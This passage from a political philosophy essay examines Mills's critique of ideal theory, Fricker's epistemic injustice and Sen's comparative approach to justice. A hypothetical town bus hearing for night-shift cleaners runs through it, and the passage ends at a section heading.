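Mills accused ideal theory of being unable to guide the repair of past wrongs, and of persisting because it serves privileged people. Evidence for the first accusation does not establish the second, because a theory could be useless for repair without serving anybody's interests.

The argument about repair is that a society in which everyone had always acted justly would have nothing to repair, so principles designed for it would not mention compensation. A theorist who has worked out those principles knows what a real society should have been like, but not what it owes the people it has wronged.

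Suppose that in the 1960s the town refused to rent homes in the centre to immigrant families. It housed them on an estate beyond the ring road and never built a pavement connecting it to the rest of the town. Most of the cleaners live there. Free and equal residents might plausibly agree to spend the same amount per head on transport in every district. But that would leave the pavement unbuilt and treat the estate as a suburb that happened to be in an awkward place.

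Stahl (2022), in *What (if anything) is ideological about ideal theory?*, rejects most of Mills's case but thinks ideal theorists can't leave the history to non-ideal theory, which comes later, because repair is part of the ideal too. The ideal theories he discusses describe a "realistic utopia", a just society that could develop out of ours. Any such society will have our past, and however just it becomes, it will need some way of responding to that past, such as compensating the victims or commemorating them.

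Stahl applies a rule from the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, who allows theorists to leave an injustice out of the ideal only if it raises no question that they want the theory to answer. Liberals can leave out slavery, because they do not need a theory to know that it is unjust, but they should not leave out economic inequality, because they want to know how much of it is acceptable. Past racial injustice is like economic inequality, because people may agree that the town wronged the families on the estate and still disagree about what it should do now.

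Stahl concludes that theorists who ignored racial history made a severe mistake, but one that an ideal theorist can correct. That seems right, although Cohen's and Habermas's formulas do not ensure that anybody will correct it. In a real discussion, the residents of the estate could bring up the 1960s themselves. But when an official only imagines the discussion, the residents will not mention why the estate is where it is unless the official knows the history and thinks to include it.

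### A contract among people who know the history

Mills wanted to keep the social contract, and in *The Racial Contract* (1997) he used it to describe how racial domination works. He argued that white people had an actual understanding, behind the contract among free and equal persons, that they would treat others as "subpersons" without the same moral and political standing. In Mills's terms, this was a model of how society works, not a proposal for what to do about it.

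Mills took up that question in *Contract and Domination* (2007), written with Carole Pateman, and returned to it in *Black Rights/White Wrongs*, which has a chapter on whether Rawls is useful for racial justice. He kept the veil of ignorance but changed what the people behind it know. They still do not know their own race, but they know that the society they are about to enter has a history of white supremacy, and they cannot choose one without such a history. Since any of them might turn out to be Black, they all have a selfish reason to want the damage repaired. Mills thought they would choose principles for ending racially unequal citizenship, racial exploitation and racial disrespect.

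In the town, we would ask what residents would want if they knew how the estate came to be there but did not know whether they lived on it. They would probably want a pavement, and a night bus at least until the town had built the pavement. They might also want the council to admit what it did.

This contract is still a hypothetical agreement among people who reason well and do not know who they are. Mills kept those idealizations and dropped the one that hid the history of oppression. His practice suggests that idealization itself was not the problem, despite what he had written about it. It also suggests that idealized deliberation could be revised so that participants are equal in the discussion but the agenda includes what some of them, or their parents, did to the others.

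Tommie Shelby, an American philosopher who works on race and justice, thinks Rawls's existing principles can do more than Mills allowed. Under Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, people with the same talents and the same willingness to use them should have the same prospects, whatever class they come from. Shelby argues that this principle can remedy socioeconomic disadvantages left by racial oppression. If children on the estate have worse prospects than equally able children in the centre, the principle requires the town to address this, and a decent bus service might well be part of the remedy.

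Mills objected that Shelby was confusing distribution (the shares people should have) with correction (what a wrongdoer owes the people it wronged). Shelby denied this. A town can use a rule about fair shares to remove a disadvantage without claiming to have given the people it wronged all that it owes them. The disagreement is narrower than it may sound. *The Category of Moral Personhood* quotes Shelby as saying that the issue is "exactly how" racial realities should figure in theorizing about racial justice. In *Dark Mores* (2019), Mills calls Shelby's book *Dark Ghettos* a major contribution to Black political thought, but sees obstacles arising from tensions between that tradition and the Anglo-American one.

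Shelby's principle would probably get the estate most of what it needs, and the homeowners might accept it more readily because it involves no accusation. But it would give the same result if the estate had ended up beyond the ring road by accident, and the residents could reasonably think it matters that this was not an accident. An apology makes sense only in response to a wrong, so Mills is right that a theory of fair shares leaves something out.

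### Does ideal theory serve the privileged?

Calling a theory ideological is a more serious charge than calling it incomplete. Stahl finds three marks of ideology in the Marxist tradition, none of which has to be intended by anyone. An ideology distorts people's view of society, this distortion tends to keep existing relations of power stable, and people hold the ideology because of causes that would shake their confidence in it if they knew about them. He thinks the first two marks are enough, since the third is very hard to prove.

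*Social freedom as ideology* (Ng, 2018) traces Mills's charge to Marx's criticism of Hegel, whose account of the state and the market contained norms that suited the class that had shaped those institutions. Mills thought ideal theory similarly reflected the interests and experience of middle- and upper-class white men, who were heavily over-represented in philosophy. People who do not suffer from an injustice can more easily put off thinking about it.

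Mills's evidence was largely about what philosophers had failed to discuss. Walters reports two of his examples in *Non-ideal Theory as Ideology*. A five-volume collection published in 1999 contained 88 essays from three decades of writing on Rawls, and only one dealt with race. The second example concerns *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by Robert Nozick, a libertarian who held that people are entitled to whatever they acquire justly. One of his three basic principles requires rectifying unjust acquisitions, which has obvious implications for Native Americans and Black Americans, yet the book led to little discussion of reparations.

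Walters also counted the publications that cite Nozick's book and mention "reparations". There were 18 in the first decade, 31 in the second, 78 in the third and 293 between 2004 and 2014. Academic publishing grew a great deal over those forty years, so we can't tell from these raw numbers how far Mills's essay was responsible for the increase. But Nozick's theory did not change over that period, so the theory itself can't be the whole explanation for why earlier readers rarely wrote about its implications for reparations.

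*Mills, The racial contract and ideal theory* (2024) argues that Mills could have condemned philosophy's neglect of race without criticising ideal theory, because something else is to blame. One obvious possible cause is the make-up of the profession, which Mills himself emphasised. A department with no members from the estate might neglect the estate whatever method it used.

Stahl reconstructs another of Mills's arguments, which is about the method itself. To describe a just society, we have to know which injustices to remove from the actual one. Privileged people in an unjust society are bad at noticing some of its injustices, so they will tend to leave some of these in the ideal. They will mislead themselves if they think power has not affected the result.

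The history of deliberative theory gives this argument some support, since theorists overlooked internal exclusion for years. Stahl replies that non-ideal theorists have blind spots too, because they also need to notice an injustice before they can address it. Ideal theorists can admit that they may be wrong and make an effort to read what people from marginalized groups have written.

Deliberative theorists eventually did this, which shows that the ideal could be corrected, but only after Young and Sanders had published their objections. A theorist working alone, or an official imagining what the cleaners would say, hears no such objections.

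Stahl is also unconvinced that ideal theory keeps unjust arrangements stable. He thinks the most likely way it could do so is by crowding out other work. If supervisors and hiring committees regard it as the only serious kind of political philosophy, fewer people will study reparations. But to blame ideal theory as such, we would have to assume that even a radical ideal theory would have done the same damage and that something better would have taken its place, and neither assumption is obvious.

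An ideal of deliberation might protect the powerful more directly, because they can borrow its vocabulary. If the chair of a council hearing describes it as an open discussion among equals, a cleaner who complains about the hearing can seem like a bad loser. This is plausible and close to what Sanders feared, but it is a conjecture about how people respond to such language and needs its own evidence.

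### An ideal made against colonial rule

Táíwò offers the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu as an example of how ideal theory can serve people resisting domination, not only the privileged. In the 1990s and 2000s, Wiredu defended "consensual democracy" as a form of government for African states, drawing mainly on the traditions of the Ashanti, who lived in much of what is now Ghana. He wanted representatives to deliberate until they reached consensus, rather than have parties compete for a majority, partly to put minorities in a better position.

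Wiredu was writing for a whole continent that had recently emerged from colonial rule. A theory built around relations between Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda would not have helped people in Togo much. On Táíwò's reading, Wiredu generalised because he understood how varied and complicated the continent's histories were.

Wiredu's proposal can reasonably be counted as ideal theory, even though he began with real institutions and a real political problem, because he described an ideal of democratic deliberation for many societies whose histories he had not examined. The example is therefore strong evidence against the claim that such ideals can serve only the privileged. Mills's question about what an ideal leaves out is still worth asking of Wiredu's. Ashanti society had chiefs and slaves, and when the heads of lineages agree, they may be agreeing on behalf of people they have not consulted.

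### Can non-ideal theory be ideological too?

Matthew Adams, whom Walters quotes, directs Mills's charge at non-ideal theory instead. He attributes the growing suspicion of ideal theory to capitalist and managerial attitudes in universities, where people increasingly expect research to have a practical use. He argues that non-ideal theory suits administrators who want results, and so reinforces the arrangements that made it popular.

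Walters makes a related objection to method. Non-ideal theorists often look for achievable steps and take many existing constraints as given, which he thinks rules out more radical possibilities before anyone has argued against them. His example is Elizabeth Anderson, an American philosopher who has described how employers dominate their workers. She proposes to make leaving a job easier, place legal limits on employers, and give workers constitutional rights and a voice in running the firm. Walters is sympathetic to these reforms, but none of them would get rid of capitalism, which a reader might see as the cause of the domination.

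The same thing could easily happen at the bus hearing. A practical reformer would move the hearing to a better time, pay the cleaners to attend and invite their union. These are good ideas, but nobody would ask why the offices need cleaning at four in the morning, or why the cleaners earn too little to run a car. Someone who started by imagining a fair town might ask both questions.

Walters's criticism also reveals a weakness in Mills's. Mills suspects that ideal theorists like their method because it lets them put off dealing with racism, while Walters's radical suspects non-ideal theorists of using theirs to put off dealing with capitalism. The suspicions are about equally plausible, and neither comes with much evidence about why philosophers choose their methods. Since both sides can make the same accusation, it is better to look at what a particular theory leaves out.

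Walters concludes that philosophers should move back and forth between the two approaches, without a rule for when to use which. Brännmark doubts that there is a sharp boundary between them. He describes a continuum from strongly ideal to strongly non-ideal theory, and thinks philosophers should move away from the strongly ideal end. The continuum fits deliberative theory well, since Rawls's veil is more idealized than Cohen's procedure, and Mills's revised contract is less idealized than Rawls's.

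### Fixed concepts and fetishes

Stahl rejects Mills's version of the ideology charge and offers his own. He reads Marx and Engels as holding that people's concepts express distinctions they already make in their shared practices. If so, concepts such as justice have no fixed meaning that a philosopher can work out once and apply everywhere. Stahl argues that ideal theorists must assume that fundamental political concepts are unique and unchanging. That assumption does harm because subordinate groups often need to challenge the concepts themselves, and it makes their challenge look like a misunderstanding.

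For example, if a route is safe when the police have recorded no assaults on it, then the ring road is safe and the cleaner who walked along it has no grounds for complaint. By telling her story, she invites the council to understand "safe" differently, so that a route isn't safe if people have to walk in front of lorries. An official who thinks the word's meaning was already settled will conclude only that she is confused about the statistics.

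Stahl's argument depends on a disputed theory of meaning, and he says it works only for people who reject the assumption that concepts are fixed. Deliberative theorists also have a partial defence, because they replaced their own central concept of "reasons" with "relevant considerations", and Habermas's participants can argue about what "safe" means. Stahl's objection applies more clearly to someone who fixes the terms first and then works out what everyone would agree to.

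Friedrich (2026) redescribes the fault as fetishism. Marx used that word for treating a commodity's value as a property of the thing itself, when it comes from relations among the people who make and exchange it. Similarly, people might treat a deliberative ideal as an authority in its own right, forgetting that particular theorists chose its conditions for particular purposes and might have left something out.

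This version has the advantage that a critic does not have to prove the ideal false or find out whose interests it serves. A sound ideal can become a fetish if people stop asking what it is for. But so can nearly anything, including testimony and non-ideal theory, so the charge gives us reason to be careful with ideals but does not help us decide which ones to reject.

### What survives for deliberation

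Mills's claim about repair is more defensible than his claim about privilege. Idealized deliberation can be harmless, but it hides oppression and becomes seriously misleading when someone draws conclusions about real people from an imagined discussion that leaves out what has happened to them. This combines Táíwò's point about inference with Mills's point about history.

The assumption of equal power does little harm when people use the ideal to criticise a real discussion, because they are looking for where that discussion falls short of the ideal. Using the ideal as a target for institutions can help people design a better hearing, but a hearing among people who are equal now may still ignore what the town did in the 1960s unless somebody puts it on the agenda.

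The danger is greatest when an official uses hypothetical agreement to show that a decision is legitimate. Suppose he reports that the cleaners would accept a taxi after a full and fair discussion. He has had to imagine cleaners with more time, information and power than the real ones. He should also have to say whether these imagined cleaners knew why their estate has no pavement. If they did, they might have asked for the pavement as well as the bus.

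## Can an imagined deliberation hear people who are disbelieved or lack the words?

Suppose the official who favours the taxi reads up on the estate, then imagines a discussion in which the cleaners know its history and everybody listens to them fairly. He still has to decide what the cleaners say. If the town's officials have seldom believed night workers, or have never quite understood them, he may have very little idea what they would say.

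Philosophers call such failures epistemic injustice, meaning wrongs that people suffer as knowers. The British philosopher Miranda Fricker distinguished testimonial injustice, in which listeners do not believe a speaker, from hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack shared concepts for their experience, as women did before sexual harassment had a name. Anyone imagining a deliberation can easily stipulate listeners who believe the right people, but will find it much harder to supply a concept that he or she lacks.

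### Tom Robinson's trial

Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, takes her main example from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, an all-white jury tries Tom Robinson, a young Black man, for raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and that a childhood accident disabled Robinson's left arm. When asked why he did odd jobs for her without pay, Robinson says he felt sorry for her. His answer is true, but it ruins his case because the jurors cannot accept that a Black man might pity a white girl. They convict him, and Fricker stresses that they sincerely believe he is guilty.

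Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice about a speaker's identity leads a listener to give her less credibility than she deserves. The listener need not believe the stereotype, since stereotypes can influence people who reject them. Not every misjudgement is a testimonial injustice. In another of Fricker's examples, an ethicist discounts a man's opinion on ethics because a website lists him under medical sciences, when he is a medical ethicist. Her mistake is perhaps careless, but it does not insult him as a knower.

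Sanders had described audiences who disregard some speakers whatever they say. Fricker adds that listeners owe it to a speaker to match their trust to the evidence that she is telling the truth. Listeners who fail to do this also harm themselves because, as Fricker points out in a later essay, *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance* (2016), they miss the speaker's evidence, doubts and questions as well as her conclusions.

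Fricker thinks that giving someone too much credibility is rarely an injustice. Credibility, unlike money, is not in limited supply, so a listener can give everyone as much as they deserve. Her one likely exception is a boy from a ruling elite whom people flatter so consistently that he becomes dogmatic and closed to criticism. Over many years they make a fool of him, though no single compliment wrongs him.

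José Medina, who works on race and the theory of knowledge, agrees that credibility is not scarce. But he argues in *The relevance of credibility excess in a proportional view of epistemic injustice* that people judge it by comparison, so undeserved trust in one speaker tends to go with undeserved distrust of another. The trial supports his view. Fricker herself calls it a "zero-sum contest" between Robinson's word and Ewell's, and the jurors could hardly acquit Robinson without deciding that Ewell had lied.

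The same thing can happen without hostility. If the chair of the bus hearing assumes that an official's passenger count must be right, he will conclude that a cleaner who says it left out the four o'clock bus is mistaken, even if he thinks she is honest. To treat her fairly, he has to trust the official less.

### Testimony that speakers cut short

The American philosopher Kristie Dotson, quoted in The Feminist Wire, defines two kinds of silencing. In testimonial quieting, an audience fails to recognise a speaker as someone who knows things. In testimonial smothering, a speaker who expects a bad audience limits her own testimony to what the audience has shown it can understand.

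Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, require the risk of misunderstanding or misuse to be reasonable, which separates smothering from ordinary shyness. *Testimonial smothering and domestic violence disclosure in clinical contexts* suggests that smothering may help explain why so many women abused at home say nothing about it to doctors and nurses, who therefore have no testimony to disbelieve.

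At the bus hearing, a cleaner might leave out that a man followed her home in March, because she expects the homeowners to conclude that the estate is full of criminals. In *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011), Dotson holds the audience responsible for silences like this. She argues that speakers depend on their listeners, and that listeners fail them through a harmful kind of ignorance. This failure is hard to detect because a transcript would show the cleaner speaking without interruption.

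### A wrong without a name

In the mid-1970s Carmita Wood worked in the nuclear physics department at Cornell University, where a professor sexually harassed her. She had to explain his behaviour to an official but could not make it intelligible. She found it upsetting, intimidating and demeaning, but none of these words quite captured it. She then met other women with similar experiences, and they decided to hold a public meeting. They needed a name for the problem so that they could advertise the meeting, and somebody suggested "sexual harassment".

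This is Fricker's central case of hermeneutical injustice. People in every group can use the shared concepts, but some groups have had much more influence over what those concepts are. A person whose group has had little influence is more likely to have an experience that she needs to explain but cannot. The official who failed to understand Wood may have been patient and free of prejudice. The professor also lacked the concept, and Fricker grants that this kept him from understanding what he was doing. But she denies that he suffered an injustice, because the concept's absence worked to his advantage.

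Testimonial injustice can produce these gaps. If listeners keep dismissing what a group's members say, the group's ideas never become widely shared, and its next speaker has fewer words that her listeners know.

At first, Wood lacked the words to explain her experience even to herself. Fricker puts Joe, the hero of Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, at the other extreme. He knows exactly what is happening to him: a religious fanatic is stalking him. But the police have no box for it on their form.

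Some groups fall between these two cases because they understand their situation well but cannot get others to see it. Fricker cites Mike and Trevor Phillips, who grew up in Britain after the Second World War as the children of Caribbean immigrants. White Britons thought in terms of accepting or rejecting the newcomers, who already considered themselves British citizens and did not believe it was up to Britain to accept or reject them.

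### Concepts that listeners refuse

In *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012), the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus argues that Fricker's account misses a type of injustice that arises from two ways in which knowledge is social. People's positions in society affect what they notice, and people depend on one another for the means to understand it. Marginalized people are well placed to see where the usual concepts do not fit, and may develop better ones. The injustice occurs, as Kim Hall explains in *The Routledge Handbook of Epistemic Injustice* (2017), when people in dominant positions refuse to let this knowledge inform their view of the world. Pohlhaus calls this willful hermeneutical ignorance and uses it to reinterpret Robinson's trial. The jurors could have asked almost any Black resident of the county whether a Black man might feel sorry for a poor white neighbour.

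Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, uses "hermeneutical dissent" for cases in which marginalized groups have produced their own ways of understanding what happens to them. Fricker replies that her account always allowed for such cases. A few years after Wood's group first met, for example, feminists used "sexual harassment" fluently among themselves while many employers still did not know what the term meant.

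Fricker still maintains that a listener who lacks a concept is normally not to blame. She contrasts this with what Mills called "white ignorance", in which white people fail to grasp facts about race, often because it suits them, even though they usually have all the concepts they need. For example, British films about the Second World War left out the Black soldiers who fought in it, although any viewer could have understood that they were there. Fricker accepts that the two can overlap when a dominant group suppresses a concept as well as the facts.

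A council that has never heard of a concept can learn it from the people who use it, but one that has heard of it and refuses to use it needs a different sort of pressure. Philosophers who neglected race may have been like the second council, because people had been publicly demanding racial justice since at least the civil rights movement, as Mills points out in a lecture, *Theorizing Racial Justice*.

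### Who writes the participants' lines?

A theorist can remove testimonial injustice from an imagined deliberation by stipulating that nobody in it is prejudiced. If we imagine Robinson's jurors without their racism, they acquit him, because they already have all the evidence they need. This works because Harper Lee has told the reader what Robinson would say and that it is true. The official who imagines the cleaners has to make up what they would say, and the outcome depends on that as well as on how others receive it.

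Someone imagining a deliberation can only draw on what has reached him. If his colleagues have brushed off the cleaners' complaints for years, the files may contain none of them. If the cleaners expected this and kept their remarks short, the minutes will make it look as if they had little to complain about. Even if he imagines perfectly fair listeners, they will hear only those shortened remarks.

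Mills criticised ideal theory in these terms in *Through a Glass, Whitely*, his 2018 presidential address to a division of the American Philosophical Association. He argued that Rawls's framework rests on an unrecognised ideology, and so denies testimonial and hermeneutical justice to the people whose exclusion it should help correct. This is slightly unfair, since only people can disbelieve someone, but Fricker's concepts do help explain why ideal theorists might not hear from the people who could tell them what they had left out.

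Fricker also identified a "pre-emptive" testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads people not to ask members of some groups for information. An official does the cleaners this injustice if he imagines their views instead of asking them because he assumes they have nothing to add, even if the audience he imagines listens to them courteously. He does not do it to people who are not yet born, since he cannot ask them.

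Interviewing the cleaners first and using their answers would help a great deal, but Medina (2013) explains in *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities* why it would not be enough. He distinguishes an informant, who supplies what an inquirer asks for, from the inquirer, who chooses the questions and interprets the answers. Treating someone as an informant is wrong only if she is never allowed to be anything else. In a fair exchange, the two must be able to swap roles.

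The interviewed cleaners can tell the official when they finish work and how they get home, but they are not present when he later imagines the discussion. They cannot ask him then why the council counted passengers in August, or point out that he has misunderstood them, and the cleaners he imagines can ask only questions he has thought of himself.

### Reasoning well with the same concepts

Even if the official imagines participants who reason better than he does, they may not come up with a concept he lacks.

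Moral philosophers often test their views by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together, a result Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Haslanger (2021), in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, argues that this method is biased towards the status quo when people apply it only to their moral judgements and undisputed facts. She is concerned with ideology, by which she means shared meanings that help to sustain injustice. These meanings shape the judgements we start from and the facts we notice, so we can make everything cohere and still leave the injustice in place.

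She quotes a passage by Adam Smith that makes a good test. Smith counted something as a necessity if even the poorest respectable person would be ashamed to appear in public without it. He reported that custom in eighteenth-century Scotland had made leather shoes a necessity for men of the lowest rank, but that women of that rank could go barefoot without discredit. Suppose people in Smith's Scotland hold a scrupulously fair discussion of what poor relief should cover. They agree that everyone should have the necessities, confirm Smith's facts about shame, and vote to provide shoes for men but not for women. Nobody has argued badly or disliked women, and the women might even agree.

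Haslanger thinks the best any inquiry can achieve is a coherent balance among all our beliefs, including those about history and society. But she objects to seeking that balance alone or with too little material.

The same thing could have happened to Wood. A panel of fair and intelligent people in 1970 would have had concepts such as flirting, rudeness and assault. They could have believed everything she said and concluded that the professor was rude and should apologise. They might also have invented the concept of sexual harassment, since real people did so a few years later. But nothing in the rules of good argument would have led them to it, and the women who did invent it had been comparing experiences and planning a public meeting.

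### Would fully informed people have the concept?

A defender of idealized deliberation can reply that the ideal requires full information. If it matters what walking along the ring road is like, ideal deliberators know. If they need the concept of sexual harassment to understand Wood, they have it. On this view, the 1970 panel was not an ideal deliberation, and an official who leaves something out has imagined the deliberation incorrectly, which is no objection to the ideal.

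This reply is hard to refute as a claim about what makes a decision legitimate, because there may be a truth about what fully informed people would accept even if nobody knows it. The reply also lets a critic explain what was wrong with the law in 1970 by saying that people who fully understood Wood's situation would not have accepted it. Difference democrats should be reluctant to give up that explanation.

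But anyone who uses the ideal to test a particular decision has to specify what full information includes. In 1970, a conscientious list of facts about working conditions would have covered pay, hours and injuries, but not sexual harassment, which did not yet have a name to look up. Telling people to include everything relevant does not help, since they have to judge relevance with the concepts they already have.

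The reply works better for missing facts than for missing concepts. Anyone who asks whether Caribbean soldiers fought for Britain can soon find out that they did, and can then imagine deliberators who know this. But someone has to think to ask, and that may well be a person whose father was one of those soldiers.

The defender could also stipulate that every participant knows what it is like to hold every position in the town, so that the homeowner knows what nine years of night shifts do to a person, but this creates two problems. If everyone has everyone's experience, they hardly count as different people, and one of them could reason for all of them, as with Rawls's parties behind the veil. The official, who has never worked nights, would also have to predict what he would think if he had.

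People learn a lot about lives unlike their own from conversation and books, and many white readers first learned what a trial like Robinson's might involve from a novel by a white woman. An official who has listened to night workers for years can probably predict much of what they would say about a timetable, but he is more likely to be wrong about things they have not yet put into words.

Some knowledge also comes from organising with other people. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Social Epistemology* traces standpoint epistemology to the philosopher Nancy Hartsock, who held that marginalized people are especially likely to understand their marginalization if they engage in political activism. Haslanger agrees that being marginalized is not enough to produce this understanding. People can know well how to take part in a practice that harms them without seeing what is wrong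 with it, so even a group that includes everyone affected may not challenge it.

She describes how consciousness raising can change this. It often begins when someone balks at something she is supposed to put up with. That person tells others in the same position and finds out whether they share the trouble. If they do, they look for words for it, form a hypothesis about its causes, and test that against other evidence. They have a claim to make on everyone else only after they have done this.

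Haslanger's example is the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black women who began meeting in 1974. They discovered that people had considered all of them ugly because they were clever, and they coined the term "smart-ugly" for this. In another such group, Wendy Sanford heard other women describe what we now call postnatal depression. Within 45 minutes she realised that what she and her husband had blamed on her was not a personal failing.

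The defender can extend the reply again by imagining that the cleaners have already organised. But the official would then have to work out the history of a movement that does not exist, including who turned up, what they found they had in common and what they named it. He might guess some of this, but he could not honestly tell the council that the result is what the cleaners would accept.

The reply therefore preserves the ideal as an account of what would make a decision legitimate, but makes it much harder to know whether a particular decision meets that standard.

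### What people can do by turning up

Real participants can raise issues nobody asked about and reject the question itself. Suppose a fair-minded official in the 1950s had imagined a debate about whether Britain should accept its Caribbean immigrants. He might have written moving speeches for them in favour of acceptance, but an actual immigrant could have rejected the question because he was already British.

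They can also show others what an offence meant. In 2019 girls at a high school in Maryland learned that boys had circulated a list rating their looks to the hundredth of a point. The school gave one boy detention and considered the matter closed. As Haslanger recounts, about forty girls then protested, and the school held a two-and-a-half-hour discussion that included the boys who had made the list. Several girls spoke about abuse and harassment they had experienced. The boy responsible said afterwards that it was easy for him to lose sight of the consequences of what he did. We can't tell how long this awareness lasted, but he had evidently not learned as much from the detention.

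Still, people can be present and not be heard. Robinson was in the courtroom with an excellent lawyer, and Wood was able to speak to the official. In one respect an imagined discussion is better than a real one, because its participants have no reason to hold back. In a real discussion, a cleaner has several reasons to hold back if her manager is sitting in the front row.

People may also have good reasons to keep what they understand to themselves. Fricker quotes the writer Alice Walker, who grew up in the segregated American South. Her parents discussed white people "as if they were the weather", something to put up with and avoid. Explaining this view to white people would have been pointless and possibly dangerous. A council cannot demand that the cleaners share everything they know, and it should not take their silence to mean that they know nothing.

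People can work out an explanation of their situation together and still be wrong. Haslanger points out that neo-Nazis and opponents of vaccination also meet, compare grievances and come to see the world differently. She therefore wants groups to test their explanations against the best available evidence, and she treats even a well-supported claim as one consideration among others in a wider political process. The members of a subordinated group will not all agree, so two cleaners at a hearing may be wrong about what the others want.

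Before the hearing, the official can still use his imagination to check for disbelief by asking himself whether he would doubt the cleaner's passenger count if a homeowner had produced it. He cannot find a missing concept this way. To find one, the council would do better to pay for a room where the cleaners can meet without their manager or any officials, and then let them put an item on the agenda in their own words, even if nobody at the council understands it yet.

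## Can procedures be compared without a picture of the perfect one?

An official may be able to tell a better hearing from a worse one even if he can't work out what fully informed cleaners would say. If he moves the bus hearing to an hour when the cleaners are free, more of them will come, and he can see that this is an improvement without a theory of the ideal hearing.

Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, built a general argument about justice on judgements like this one. He published it in a 2006 article, "What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?", and expanded it in a 2009 book, *The Idea of Justice*. In a lecture with the same title as the book, Sen (2008) complains that political philosophers have mostly asked what a perfectly just society would be like. He calls this the "transcendental" question and prefers a comparative approach, which ranks the available options as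 more or less just. One of his examples is the United States, where more than 40 million people then had no medical insurance. A country with all the same faults, except that everyone was insured, would still be far from perfect, but it would be better. A theorist who sorts societies only into "just" and "not just" would have to call both countries "not just".

### Mountains, paintings and Charlie Chaplin

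Sen claims that knowing the perfect option is neither necessary nor sufficient for ranking the others.

We don't need a picture of the perfect procedure to compare two others, because a comparison usually depends only on the two things being compared. We can prefer a Picasso to a Dalí without identifying the perfect painting, which may not exist. Knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain in the world doesn't help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley.

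A picture of the perfect society is not enough to compare real ones, because societies fall short of perfection in different respects. One government closes newspapers, another bans a religion, and a third lets the poor fall far behind. A perfectly just society would do none of these things, but we still have to decide how serious each of them is before we can say which country is furthest from perfection. Stemplowska (2014) gives an example in *Sen's Modest Justice*. Suppose perfect justice required a single global state. Knowing this would not help us decide whether Brazil or Slovakia should have a seat on the United Nations Security Council.

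Mountains illustrate this second claim poorly, because height is a single quantity. Anyone who knew how far each peak fell short of Everest could rank them all.

Even the first claim does not hold for every kind of comparison. Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, gives the example of a Charlie Chaplin look-alike contest. A judge who had never seen Chaplin could not rank the contestants, because looking more like Chaplin is all that makes one of them better than another. Sen's examples therefore do not settle the matter by themselves, because we also have to ask whether justice is more like height or more like resembling Chaplin.

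It seems we can compare hearings without a picture of the perfect one. A hearing is fairer when people can get to it, speak at it and have others consider what they say. These things would matter even if nobody had ever described an ideal hearing.

### When all the criteria agree

In another of Sen's examples, three children want the same flute. One of them made it, another plays best, and the third has no other toys. Each child has a good claim to it that doesn't depend on favouritism, and Sen doubts that impartial people would all choose the same child. If they cannot agree about a flute, they are unlikely to agree on a complete account of the perfectly just society.

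But they can agree on a good deal. Imagine a fourth child, who did not make the flute, can't play it and has a cupboard full of toys. Whichever reason we favour, giving the flute to any of the first three would be better than giving it to the fourth.

In this partial ranking, one option is better than another if it is at least as good by every reasonable criterion and better by at least one. If the criteria conflict, the pair stays unranked. Sen thinks some pairs will never be ranked, either because we lack information or because the considerations conflict even when we have all of it. He doesn't regard this as a failure. Kamm (2011), in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, describes him as holding that we can answer some comparative questions without being able to answer them all.

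The method may also never lead to a perfect option. A series of comparisons is certain to identify a best option only if the ranking is complete and consistent and the list of options is finite.

People with different ideals can still agree on the next step. Stemplowska imagines a physics laboratory with nine men and one woman that could change the ratio to eight men and two women. Some people think justice requires equal numbers, while others think it requires only enough women to prevent discrimination in later appointments. Both groups have a reason to admit another woman. Stemplowska takes this to show that ideals are useful, since each group uses its own to explain its choice. But the example also supports Sen, because the laboratory can act before anyone has settled which ideal is right.

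### Three ways to hold a hearing

In this invented example, a town is choosing between three procedures for its public hearings, and an evaluator has scored each out of ten on three criteria. Speaking time is how close people of low status come to an equal share of the talking. Uptake is how much the others consider what those people say. Access is how easily the people affected can attend.

| Procedure | Speaking time | Uptake | Access |
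|---|---|---|---|
| X: small moderated meetings in the afternoon | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Y: the usual hearing at seven | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Z: an open meeting with a strict timer and no replies | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Sen's work on inequality suggests one reason to include uptake. He objects to judging how well off people are by their resources alone, because a disabled person can do far less than others with the same income. Similarly, a speaker can do less with three minutes at the microphone if the audience ignores her.

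X scores higher than Y on all three criteria, so anyone who cares about those criteria can judge X better, whatever weight they give to each. They can do this without imagining a perfect hearing or assigning exact scores, because they only need to judge which procedure does better on each criterion.

X and Z are unranked because Z gives people of low status more time to speak than X does, but they get less consideration and have more trouble attending. Y and Z are also unranked, because Y does slightly better on uptake. The town can therefore stop considering Y and argue about X and Z.

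X and Z are not equally good. Suppose a better moderator raised X's uptake from 5 to 6. That would improve X, so if X had been exactly as good as Z, it would now be better than Z. But the two would still be unranked, because Z would still give people more time to speak.

Someone might hope to break the deadlock by measuring how far each procedure is from a perfect one, which would score (10, 10, 10). A common way of doing this is to take each shortfall, square it and add up the results:

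| Weights | X's distance from perfection | Z's distance from perfection | Nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria count equally | 16 + 25 + 9 = 50 | 9 + 64 + 16 = 89 | X |
| Speaking time counts nine times | 144 + 25 + 9 = 178 | 81 + 64 + 16 = 161 | Z |

Both rows use the same perfect hearing, yet a different procedure comes out ahead in each. Z overtakes X once speaking time counts about 6.6 times as much as each of the other criteria. The town can't find the right weight by studying the perfect hearing more closely, because every score there is ten, so people who disagreed about X and Z will now disagree about the weights.

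The town could just as well measure from the worst possible hearing, which would score (0, 0, 0). With equal weights, X is further from the worst hearing (110 against 89). If speaking time counts nine times as much, Z is further from it (481 against 398). Both verdicts are the same as before. Barrett argues more generally that a dystopia can serve as a benchmark just as well as an ideal can.

Judging procedures by their distance from the ideal also raises the problem of the second best, which is that the available option most like the ideal is not always the best.

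### Who chooses the criteria?

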